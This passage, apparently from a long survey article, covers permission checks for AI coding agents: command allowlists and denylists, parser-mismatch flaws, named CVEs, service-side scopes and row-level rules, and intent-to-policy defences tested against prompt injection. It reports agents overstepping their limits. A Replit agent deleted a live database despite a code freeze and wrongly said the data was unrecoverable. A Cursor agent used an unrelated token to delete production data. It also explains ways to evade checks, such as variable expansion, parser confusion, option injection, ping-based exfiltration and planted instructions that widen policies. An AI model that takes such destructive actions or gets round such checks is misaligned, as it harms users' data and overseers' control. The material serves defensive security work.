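The star stands for any text, so the words before it determine how much a rule covers. "git log *" permits only viewing a project's history, while "git *" permits everything Git can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The coding agent CodeBuddy uses almost the same notation, as WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* shows.

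Claude Code also treats a built-in set of commands, including ls, cat, grep and find, as read-only and runs them without asking. It still asks the user when a find command contains "-delete", even if there is a rule "Bash(find *)". To avoid this prompt in the log task, the user would have to write a rule with the command's full text.

Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because it covers only the usual way of starting that program. Cursor's maker told HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, that its own allowlist is "best-effort, not a security boundary".

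### How the text differs from what runs

The command `cat "$REPORT"` prints a file whose name doesn't appear in the command's text, because Bash fills in the variable's value just before it runs cat. Bash also replaces an unquoted star with the names of matching files, and if one of those names looks like an option, the program treats it as one. Claude Code therefore asks before it runs sort, sed, find or git with an unquoted star.

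One text can also contain several commands. A rule that permits `git status` shouldn't approve all of `git status && npm test`, so Claude Code splits the text at `&&`, semicolons, line breaks and similar separators. Every part needs approval, and one forbidden part blocks them all.

Some commands exist only to run others. In `timeout 30 npm test`, the program `timeout` runs the tests and stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code removes `timeout` and a few similar words before comparing the rest with the rules. It doesn't do this for tools such as `devbox`, which runs commands in a project's own environment, so a rule for `devbox run *` permits any command after `devbox run`. The tool server mcp-shell had a more basic version of this problem. Its "secure mode" compared only the first word with a list of permitted programs, which included Bash by default, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55581*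 (2026).

Options and arguments can change what a familiar program does. For example, `uniq names.txt` prints a file without repeated lines, but `uniq names.txt short.txt` overwrites `short.txt` with the result. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that arguments are hard to filter because blocking all of them would make most commands useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing every option of every permitted program.

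*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) measured how often checkers get this wrong. Li gave the same commands to the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents and to Bash in an isolated container, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. The policy allowed only reading. Fifty-five of the commands used only programs on the permitted list, but with arguments or settings that made them write a file or start another program. Continue's checker approved 9 of the 55, Mistral Vibe's approved 20, and the other six approved between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe did fairly well because its developers had written safeguards for 15 specific programs, but these still missed more than a third of the cases.

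The text of a command often only refers to the code that will run. `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests, and the agent may have just edited those settings. Reading the script first helps in simple cases, but no checker can predict the behaviour of every program. Even `git status` can start another program if the project's Git settings name one. NVD's *CVE-2026-67623* describes this happening in Mistral Vibe, which automatically ran `git status` in any project the user opened.

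### Two readings of the same text

The checker and the shell may divide a command's text differently, even if the command involves no hidden script or unusual option. In `echo "Done; 212 logs deleted"`, the semicolon is part of a message, but a checker that splits at every semicolon would find a second command called "212" and refuse a harmless line. The opposite mistake is dangerous, because a checker that treats a real separator as part of a message approves a command it never examined.

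Even careful designs can mishandle quotation marks. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) reports that two parts of Jing's checker followed different rules for quotation marks, so text with a semicolon inside quotes was neither split nor judged. None of the 313 test cases from an earlier version of the project had revealed this error.

Checks that use a well-known parser can still misread commands. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both rely on tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that turns a command into a tree of its parts. Li found that in certain two-line inputs, the parser treats the second command as more text for the first. Both products therefore approved the input as a harmless echo, and Bash also ran the second command, even when a deny rule named it.

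*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces many flaws to the assumption that a check can identify a command from its text. Of 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, 77 concerned the component that decides which commands may run. Some involved shortened option names, which many programs accept but a rule against the full name misses. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that, of 11 open-source agents surveyed by the company Adversa AI, only Continue blocked every attempt to exploit such mismatches. Continue also did best in Li's 55 cases but still approved nine.

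### How incomplete denylists are

A denylist has to include every command that can produce the forbidden effect. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public projects on GitHub. They used a language model to guess which file operations each list was meant to prevent and to generate other commands that might have the same effect. They then ran those commands in a sandbox and counted only the ones that did.

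Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed something they were meant to block. One list named six commands, including cat, head and grep, that print files with passwords and other settings, but it omitted cp and diff, which can print the same files. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average. Some omissions were deliberate, because blocking the missing command would also prevent many harmless uses in ordinary work.

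Anthropic's developers made a similar omission in Claude Code. Its automatic mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as Python and Bash, and sends commands that run them to a model for review even if the user has allowed them. Chen and Lin found that the list left out AWK, a text-processing program on nearly every Unix system that can also start a shell.

### A diagnostic command that disclosed secrets

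Allowlists are safer in principle, since the agent has to ask before running a command that was left off the list. But every command on the list has to be harmless in all its uses. In 2025, Claude Code's default allowlist included ping, and instructions in a code file could make the agent use it to leak secret keys. When ping is given a domain name instead of a numerical address, the computer looks the name up, and the request, including any data in the name, can reach a server run by the domain's owner.

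In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, the finder reports demonstrating the leak to Anthropic. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The flaw affected Claude Code versions before 1.0.4, and Anthropic later forced users of old versions to update, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025).

The allowlist permitted ping as a diagnostic command, but here the command disclosed secret keys. Taking ping off the list closes this route, but the agent must then ask before each network test. The check would still judge each command separately, ignoring that the agent had just read the keys. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore classifies the case as a failure to control the flow of information, as well as a failure of least privilege. A sandbox without a network connection would also have stopped the lookup, whatever command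 the agent used.

### Five advisories in October 2026

Between 13 and 16 October 2026, five security advisories appeared about coding agents and a toolkit for building them. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, collects the advisories and the reports by the people who found the flaws.

| Product | What the check examined | What ran | First fixed version |
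|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The permitted command at the end of the text | That command and another one hidden in a variable's value | 2.25.4 |
| Roo Code | A shortened text that began with the permitted echo | A different command | None |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | Nothing | Code specified in an untrusted project's settings | 26.8.3 |
| Z.ai ZCode | Nothing | Commands listed in the project's settings | Unclear |
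| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Nothing in the session ID | A command introduced through the session ID | 0.2.121 |

Mistral Vibe's parser treated the variable's value as plain text because it was in quotation marks, but Bash has a feature that can run such text as a command. Roo Code removed redirections, which send a command's output to a file, before it compared the command with its lists. It removed one symbol too many, so it checked "echo" as the command, while Bash treated "echo" as the name of an output file and ran the words after it. Roo Code's developers had archived the project in May, so nobody will fix the flaw.

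Mistral Vibe and Roo Code each had a check that examined something other than what ran. KIberblick describes all five cases this way, but the other three had no relevant check. Junie and ZCode started MCP servers (programs that provide an agent with tools) because a project's settings listed them. Opening a project in ZCode was enough to run any command the project specified. The Claude Agent SDK passed the ID of an earlier session to the Claude program without checking it, so an ID that began with a hyphen could act as an option, much like the search pattern in Antigravity. This affected only applications that accept session IDs from outsiders.

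These three cases needed a check at the point where the program starts a server, or a check on the session ID. A better parser for shell commands would not have helped, because the commands never passed through the shell tool. Claude Code asks before it uses servers from a project's settings, but KIberblick points out that it can't ask in non-interactive runs and loads the servers anyway.

The fixes for Mistral Vibe and the SDK came out weeks or months before the advisories. But fixing one mismatch leaves others. In November, Li found the two-line error in version 3.1.4 of Mistral Vibe, which came out well after the version that fixed the October flaw.

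### What the repairs refuse

Parsing commands more completely interferes little with ordinary work. Li tested 161 harmless read-only commands and 316 that do more than read, using the same read-only policy for each product that supported it. ShellPlan, in the last row, is Li's own system.

| Checker | Harmless commands not approved (of 161) | Other commands wrongly approved (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
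| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 37 | 2 |
| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 |

Qwen Code, OpenCode and Gemini CLI all parse each command into a tree of its parts. They rarely refuse harmless commands, but they let many harmful ones through. Even a perfect parser wouldn't be enough, because it would find only a permitted program in the uniq example. An early version of ShellPlan that parsed commands but had no rules about each program's options approved 32 of the 55 cases with harmful arguments.

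A checker can instead refuse whatever it can't fully analyze. Codex approves only commands made of plain words joined by a few separators, which partly explains why it held back 37 harmless commands. Claude Code asks the user about any command that it can't parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. Jing's checker marks pipelines and commands inside other commands as undecidable. In a small test of 65 commands, 25 had effects outside the permitted area without the checker and none did with it, and it blocked no harmless command. The checker can't carry information from one command in a sequence to the next, or detect effects outside the file system.

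ShellPlan goes further by removing the second reading. It translates the command into a list of programs and arguments, compares each with a description of what that program may do, and then runs exactly that list without a shell. It approved none of the 55 cases. In records of agents working on real software problems, it approved 343 of 456 read-only steps from one collection and none of the 108 from another, where every command began by changing folders. ShellPlan doesn't support changing folders, although Li considers this fairly simple to add.

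ShellPlan's effect on an agent's work depends on the model. In a test where nobody was available to approve refused commands, six leading models completed all 36 of their standard programming tasks under ShellPlan. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 33 without any check, because they were worse at finding another way to write a refused command. ShellPlan also works much better for commands that read files than for commands that change them. Under a policy that allowed changes to the project, it approved only 2 of 20 ordinary file changes.

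Replacing the shell with narrow tools avoids the parsing problem. For instance, Anthropic suggests restricting downloads by blocking curl and similar commands and permitting Claude Code's separate download tool for chosen websites. The agent then can't use curl for things the tool doesn't do, such as sending test requests to a program it has just written. Some jobs are also hard to restrict this way. A run_tests tool would have a fixed name and no arguments, but it would still run whatever code the agent had put in the tests.

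The operating system can limit what a command does without interpreting its text. In Li's tests, Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases, including those the checker would have approved. The sandbox doesn't reject commands for their wording, but every task that needs to write a file fails. A second mode allows changes within the project. In the same tests, it blocked all writes outside the project and changes to Git's own data. It permitted all 20 ordinary file changes, compared with two for ShellPlan, but it would also let the agent delete every source file in the project.

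The two kinds of check can work together as long as neither switches off the other. Li found that when a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran it without the sandbox, even if the user had chosen read-only mode. So in 39 of the 55 cases, adding a rule for a harmless reading command removed the protection that would have stopped the write. Li recommends that approval never loosen the sandbox. A command that needs wider access, such as one that installs a package, would then fail even after the user approves it, until someone changes the sandbox's settings.

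## Checks at the service that holds the data

The mail provider, database or code host makes the last decision on a request before it takes effect. By then it has matched the request to a particular mailbox, table or order, so it can apply rules such as "nobody may delete this table" or "refunds over 500 dollars need a manager's approval". These rules don't have to list every way an agent could attempt an action, because a deletion request has to reach the service whether it came from a script, a shell command or a tool call.

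### Scopes, roles and rows

Most online services base the decision on an *access token*, a string that a program sends with each request to show that it may act for a user. Under OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, each token carries *scopes*, which are permissions such as reading a profile or starting a transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes scopes for specifying a type of operation but not what it acts on. In the log task, a scope for sending mail permits an email to either Dana.

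It can also be unclear which scope is narrowest. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions that allow each operation. For example, two Google scopes let a program read the details of a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One permits 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data, while the other is meant only for reading but permits 565 operations in 27 services. Each allows something the other doesn't, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant.

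Xu grouped related operations into artificial tasks. Between 30% and 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which covers Microsoft's office products, had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of those for Google. Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but permissions with the same rating can differ widely in scope. For one task, a permission that covers 355 kinds of request and one that covers 11 both have a rating of 4.

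Databases usually offer finer control. An administrator can create a *role*, an account with its own rights, and limit it to certain operations on certain tables. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, can also limit it to certain rows. Suppose the company kept its build logs and audit records in one table:

```
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON logs TO log_agent;
ALTER TABLE logs ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY old_build_logs ON logs TO log_agent
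  USING (kind = 'build' AND created_at < now() - interval '30 days');
```

With these rules, even a command to delete every row removes only build logs more than 30 days old. This protects the audit records if somebody has labelled them correctly, and it also corrects the "+3" mistake. The agent can't remove the whole table, because only the table's owner can do that.

The database applies the rules while it runs the command, so no separate checker has to interpret the SQL text. If a SELECT calls a stored function that changes data, it normally fails too, because the function runs with the caller's rights. An administrator can make a function run with its owner's rights instead, which may turn it into a confused deputy.

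### The end-to-end argument

An older and more general argument supports deciding at the service. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The file might be damaged on a disk, in memory, by faulty software or on the network. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the last of these risks. The program would still have to read the copy back from the second disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), compare it with the original's and try again if they differ. With this check in place, a more reliable network only saves some retries. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that certain functions can be complete and correct "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the ends.

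"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT, where the network checked data on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transfers were safe. One gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them with old listings by hand.

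A request to delete something by name may remove test data or customer records, depending on what the service has stored under that name. A check on the agent's machine would need a copy of the service's records to tell which, and the copy could go out of date, like Janus's record of sockets.

The rest of the argument applies less well to permission checks. A program can repeat a failed file transfer, but usually nobody can undo a deletion or a disclosure, so a permission check has to come before the action takes effect. Lower-level checks also do more than reduce retries, because a database can't protect files on a developer's laptop, and an attacker's server will accept any stolen data it receives.

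Saltzer and colleagues say that an application that needs privacy should encrypt its own messages, but that the network may also encrypt all traffic to keep a misbehaving program from deliberately exposing information. They treat these as different requirements and say that neither mechanism can fully meet both. A sandbox likewise provides protection that no remote service can.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" calls the argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, because it depends on correctly identifying the ends. For an email, one end is the mail service, which defines "send" exactly. The other end is the user, who meant to email a particular Dana.

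### Missing facts about the request

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists the typical evidence for a check on a service request: the caller, the service the token is meant for, the scope and the request's parameters. The user's original sentence isn't among them, so the mail service can't determine whether the user meant the Dana at example.net.

The service also lacks most of the agent's history. If an agent reads a customer list from a database and then emails it to a stranger, the database records only the read and the mail service records only the email.

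When two agents share a token, the service can't give them different permissions, even if one cleans up logs and the other answers customers. It also can't determine later which agent deleted a record, and revoking the token stops both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore says that servers must reliably identify the agent, the user it acts for, or both.

Even a fully understood request can have open-ended consequences. *Runtime Authorization* points out that a permitted call may return something that gives the agent further powers, such as a new account or key, and approving the call doesn't settle what the agent may do with those powers.

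### A code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose service builds apps from plain-language instructions, deleted a live database of records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, he had told it to stop making changes and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later told Lemkin the data was unrecoverable, but that he recovered it.

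The freeze was only text in a conversation, while the agent's database connection let it change live tables. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, the command "pushed" a new table structure straight to the live database. The agent needed the right to change tables because building an app involves creating and altering them. SaaStr hadn't realised that the development and live versions of the app used the same database.

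A role with read-only access to the live tables would have prevented the deletion. But with only one database, it would also have stopped the development work, because a harmless test and the deletion were both "a change to this table". Replit had to separate the two kinds of change before a permission could allow one and block the other. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases in a post that NDTV reproduced. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but can only read a copy of the live one.

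The agent's changes can still reach live data indirectly. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. It flags changes that might remove data and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the live data in that column is lost.

### A token for domain names

A later deletion is better documented, because both the customer and the provider published accounts. It happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it found that a credential didn't match. It looked for another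 one, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at the hosting company Railway.

The instructions that Crane quotes prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so a model could have followed this rule and still deleted the volume.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account, confirms that it gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, doesn't settle

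## Turning the user's request into a policy

Unlike the mail service, the harness receives the user's request, before the agent has read any log, web page or email that an outsider could have written. At that point, several research systems turn the request into explicit rules for the task. An ordinary program then enforces the rules on every tool call, so instructions the agent reads later can't change them.

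### From a sentence to rules

For the log task, suppose the agent has a tool for deleting individual files instead of a shell. The procedure might be:

1. The harness collects the inputs it trusts, such as the user's sentence, the descriptions of the tools, the date and the company directory.
2. A language model, or a template that somebody wrote in advance, turns these inputs into rules. The model has no access to the contents of the logs.
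3. The user or an administrator may review the rules.
4. The agent starts work. Before each tool call, a program compares the call with the rules and allows or blocks it.

The rules might look like this:

```
list_files:   allow in "/srv/build/logs"
delete_file:  allow if path matches "/srv/build/logs/build-*.log"
              and the file is more than 30 days old
send_email:   allow once, if to = "dana@example.com"
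all others:   deny
```

These rules protect the audit records and stop an email to the other Dana. But the user's sentence contains neither the pattern "build-*.log" nor an email address. The model had to choose both, and other choices would also fit the sentence:

| Words in the request | Possible meanings |
|---|---|
| "build logs" | Every file in the folder, or only files whose names start with "build-" |
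| "older than 30 days" | 30 days since the build, or since the last change to the file |
| "Dana" | The colleague, or the Dana outside the company |
| "a summary" | A summary of the deletions, or of what the logs contained |

The last choice changes which tools the agent needs. To summarise what the logs contain, the agent has to read them before deleting them, and the policy has to let it send Dana some of what it read.

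*Intent, Not Just Permissions*, an article by Auth0, which sells authorisation software, gives a similar example. "Schedule a meeting" might cover only creating a calendar entry, or also checking who is free, booking a room and posting a message. Auth0 considers translating requests into policies an unsolved problem. It recommends that a system refuse and ask the user when it can't match a name to a specific person or channel, because falling back on a broad permission would defeat the purpose.

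### Conseca

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed Conseca, one of the first systems of this kind, in *Contextual Agent Security*. A language model receives the request, the information the developer has chosen to trust, the tools' documentation and some example policies. For each command, the model decides whether the agent may use it, sets a condition on the arguments and gives a reason in plain English.

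In one example, Alice asks an agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject, and forbids deleting any email. The policy would block a reply with the subject "Re: Server down", even if the original email was urgent. The stated reason for the recipient condition is that the recipient must be on a list of known users, but the condition accepts any address at work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts or software to check that the reasons match the conditions.

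Choosing which information to trust involves a trade-off. The prototype trusts the names of files and folders. In the log task, that would let the policy model find audit-2026-08.log and exclude it from the deletions. But anyone who can create a file in that folder could put an instruction in the file's name, and the policy model would read it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with files and email. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under a fixed policy that blocked all changes. They also planted an email that told the reader to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks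 in urgent emails. The security test used only one planted email, but the results suggest that rules for each task can be stricter than a loose fixed policy without blocking much more work.

### IntentFlow

A rule that checks where an argument came from would accept the wrong Dana's address if it came from a trusted address book. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The paper's system, IntentFlow, compares the address itself with what the user authorised.

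IntentFlow first uses a language model to turn the request into an *intent contract*, which lists the action and the expected recipients, file paths, servers and dates. A hand-maintained directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow then checks each argument of each tool call according to the argument's role. Recipients, attachments, meeting participants, file paths and servers determine whom or what the call reaches, so their values must match the contract or appear in the request. Message text and file contents may also come from documents. IntentFlow fingerprints the approved call and checks the fingerprint again just before the tool runs, which prevents last-moment changes like the one that defeated Systrace.

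Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow on 200 synthetic attacks, each of which changed one argument:

| Changed argument | Attacks | Successful against IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, attachment, participant, file path or server | 134 | 0 |
| Database query | 34 | 0 |
| Email subject, event description, event date or file contents | 32 | 24 |

IntentFlow let 12.0% of the attacks through, compared with 50.5% for a check that considered only where each value came from. It also allowed all 200 matching harmless tasks. Part of the improvement came from a separate check on database queries, since a version that compared only recipients, participants, paths and servers with the contract let 37.0% of the attacks through.

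All 24 remaining successes changed a content field, such as the subject of an email to the right person. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of attacks in the benchmark. If every attack had been of the third kind, the success rate would have been 75%.

The test was also easier for IntentFlow than real use would be. The benchmark's answer key, called an "oracle", supplied the correct intent contracts and marked which documents contained planted text. The researchers also declared the role of each argument. The figures therefore measure how well IntentFlow applies a correct contract and don't include errors in writing one. When Ameur and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the contracts instead, none of the 400 decisions changed, but they concluded only that the benchmark doesn't test contract writing very hard. Assigning roles automatically was less reliable. On tools from six other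 connectors, their method missed 25.9% of the arguments that needed the strict check.

In a separate set of 50 attacks, all the wrong values came from trusted material. The check on origins let all 50 through, while IntentFlow stopped them all. A simplified version of CaMeL's check also stopped all 50, but because it required each value to appear word for word in the request, it refused 16 of 50 harmless tasks in which the user had referred to a person or server by another name.

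IntentFlow has trouble when it can't resolve a name. In a test of server names, it allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

### When a policy is correct

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a condition for a correct translation. Let N be the requirements in ordinary language and P the formal policy. They must agree on every decision in every state that the system can reach:

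```
for every reachable state s and every action a:
    a is acceptable under N in s   if and only if   P allows a in s
```

If P allows more than N, harmful actions can pass the check. If it allows less, the agent may be unable to finish its task. N also includes requirements from people other than the user, such as the company's rule about keeping audit records, which the user's sentence doesn't mention.

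A program can compute whether P allows an action, but the other half of the condition depends on what the words in N mean. Suppose the company forbids emailing "sensitive" data, and the summary for Dana names an unreleased product. The email is acceptable if "sensitive" covers only passwords and customer records, but not if it also covers business plans. Until somebody chooses a definition, P has no correct answer to match. The position paper calls this step *grounding*. For example, the company might define sensitive data as anything from three named folders.

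Even with grounding, the condition is hard to check, because a program still has to interpret the rest of N, and any automatic interpretation of ordinary language can be wrong. The position paper suggests restricting the form of requests and policies to make the comparison more reliable. It also calls for translators with a known limit on how far a policy can diverge from its source, but both proposals remain research problems.

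A sound monitor can't make up for a missing rule. It guarantees only that P allows every action that runs. If P allows the agent to delete every file in /srv/build/logs, a sound monitor will let it delete the audit records there. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which writes its policies as logical rules, similarly warns that determinism is different from correctness. In IntentFlow's tests, two of the benchmark's contracts wrongly listed the attacker's server as authorised, and the version that relied on the contract alone let both attacks through. The full system stopped them because it also looked up the server from the words of the request.

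Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed up For*, measured how much the quality of the policy matters. Their system forces a model's output to comply with a policy while the model is generating it, so they could change the policy and keep the same enforcement. An automated attacker had up to 100 attempts to improve each planted instruction. These are the results for AgentDojo's banking tasks with the model DiffusionGemma:

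| Policy | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Model's draft, revised with human checks | 0% | 44.4% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Written by Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.0% | 50.7% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 52.1% |

With the same model, the automatically written policies stopped every attack in AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks. The researchers revised the human-checked policies over several rounds, so those results show what is possible with a lot of care. On the banking tasks, these policies also blocked more legitimate work.

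One of the published policies shows how a rule can be left out. A user asks the agent to refund an account for the money it sent. Claude Opus 5's policy allows the agent to look up transactions and send money, but only to the account in the request. The policy's explanation mentions sending back the same amount, but the available banking rules cover only recipients and passwords, so nothing limits the amount.

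The recipient rule also switches off if the request contains no usable name or account number, for example because the number is in a bill the agent hasn't read yet. For travel and office tasks, the system instead blocks such an action until an approved source supplies the value. This is safer, but some tasks may never finish.

People can miss such gaps too. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes another system in which a model writes policies for each task. Its developers checked the policies by hand but still expected some rules to be too strict, too permissive or missing.

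### Three meanings of intent

Researchers use "intent" to mean what the user wants, what the user said, or what the agent declares it will do. The protection a check gives depends on which of these it uses.

No program can observe what the user wants. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) therefore calls "verified intent" a category error. After a purchase, a system can confirm whether it went over budget, but it can only estimate whether the purchase was what the user had in mind. Asking the user afterwards gives imperfect evidence, because people's answers depend on how the purchase turned out.

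*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) starts from the user's recorded request and keeps it separate from the system's interpretation of it. The system then authorises only the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow.

*AgenticOS*, a design mainly by researchers at Tencent, argues that an operating system should check whether an effect conforms to the task's declared intent, instead of whether a process may use a certain file or connection. Before an agent starts, it submits a *Manifest*, which lists the documents it will read, the places it will write to, the network addresses and tools it needs, and the points where a person must confirm an action. The system then builds an environment with only the functions that the Manifest calls for. An agent that declares network access gets specific functions such as SendMessage instead of general system calls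 such as connect, and an agent that doesn't declare it has no function for connecting to anything. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no measurements.

This could confine an agent tightly to the wrong task. If the log agent's Manifest lists all of /srv/build for deletion and dana@example.net as the recipient, both mistakes comply with it. *AgenticOS* describes a related problem, *intent drift*, where an agent declares data analysis but its code scans the network. It says that analysing the code can't rule this out, and adds monitoring and human confirmation. It also assumes that Manifests come from a trusted source, which is hard to reconcile with an untrusted agent submitting its own. Someone would have to compare the Manifest with the user's request.

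The table shows what can pass in the log task when a check uses one thing in place of another.

| What the check uses | What it stands in for | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | What the user wants | An email to dana@example.net, if the user typed that address by mistake |
| A quotation from the user | What the user authorised | Deleting audit records, with "Delete the build logs" as the justification |
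| The agent's declaration | The user's words | Deleting anything in /srv/build, if the agent declared it |

*Intent Contracts* (2026) requires the planning model to give a goal, an exact quotation from the user and a scope for each step. A small trusted model then decides what the user authorised and writes the tool call itself. A program can confirm that the quotation is genuine, but deciding whether it justifies the step still takes judgment. IntentFlow has a similar weakness because it accepts any value that appears in the request. If the user asks the agent to copy one file to another, IntentFlow also accepts the original file's path as a place to write, so the agent could overwrite the original.

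A declaration is less risky if it can only remove permissions. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares its purpose in advance, and an action must satisfy both this declaration and the agent's existing permissions. A wrong declaration may block useful work or fail to narrow the permissions enough, but it can't grant new permissions.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) takes its trusted intent from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, and checks the user's request against them. This can stop a user from misusing a company's agent, but it can't distinguish between the two Danas if the agent's role includes writing to people outside the company.

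### Changing the policy during a task

A fixed policy doesn't work when a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting and later asks it to send the agenda too. This case is fairly simple, because the system can write new rules from the user's new request. It is harder when the agent learns from an untrusted document that it needs another permission.

Progent lets a model update the policy after reading tool results, so text planted in those results can lead the model to widen the policy. *Trident* (2026) tested this on 45 tasks, including 43 in which untrusted content determined part of the plan. When the researchers approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. In 5.8% to 11.9% of attacked runs, the attack succeeded without any approval request showing the attacker's action, so even a perfectly attentive user could not have stopped it.

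Trident, the system that the paper proposes, divides the agent among three models. The first plans the task without reading untrusted text. The second reads that text but has no tools. The third writes the policy from the user's request, the administrator's rules and the descriptions of the tools. In the paper's example, a manager forwards a caterer's invoice and the user asks the agent to take care of it. The agent can't know whom to pay until it has processed the email, so the policy develops in stages:

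1. Before any task, an administrator writes a *root policy*, such as payments of up to $5,000 to three suppliers on file. Nobody can exceed it during a task, even with the user's approval.
2. The policy model narrows this for the task, for instance to one payment and emails to the manager and one supplier.
3. It also selects a template with a blank, such as "one payment of up to $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a supplier's record". When the agent looks up the caterer, an ordinary program fills in θ from the record. An account number in the email can't fill the blank.
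4. If the agent needs something else within the root policy, the user can approve that single call or ask for a new rule. The policy model drafts the rule from the user's words, a program checks it against the root policy, and the user confirms it.

For the log task, a similar template could permit one email to an address θ from the company directory.

The email still influences which supplier the agent looks up. The second model can pass the supplier to the planner only as a choice from a fixed list. Trident counts a choice among three suppliers as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and limits the total for the whole task. If the planner may receive at most β bits in answers and σ bits in signals of success or failure, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, with everything else held fixed. A single bit can still select a harmful action that the policy allows.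 The amount also comes from the invoice, so an attacker could raise it up to the cap.

When the researchers approved every request from Trident, between 3.4% and 4.8% of the attacks succeeded. A stronger automated attack on one of the models raised this to 10.0%. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack and asked for approval about once per task. With GPT-4.1, it cost 3.8 times as much to run as Progent.

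Trident did worse when the untrusted content decided which actions to take, completing 22% to 41% of those tasks under attack. *Trident* argues that no policy can always separate the user's intent from an attacker's for a request such as "Do what Jane's email says", because an instruction planted in the email looks like what the user asked for. On three tasks of this kind, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the researchers approved every request.

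## Human approval and model judges

Trident asks the user to approve any action its rules don't cover. Many coding agents handle uncertain actions this way, or send them to a second language model that decides in the user's place. Neither a person nor a model needs a formal policy, because both can apply any concept they understand, such as "beyond what the user asked for" or "production system", without a list of the files or servers it covers.

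The drawback of human approval and model judges is that no fixed rule determines the verdict, and sensible people can disagree. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### How people answer permission prompts

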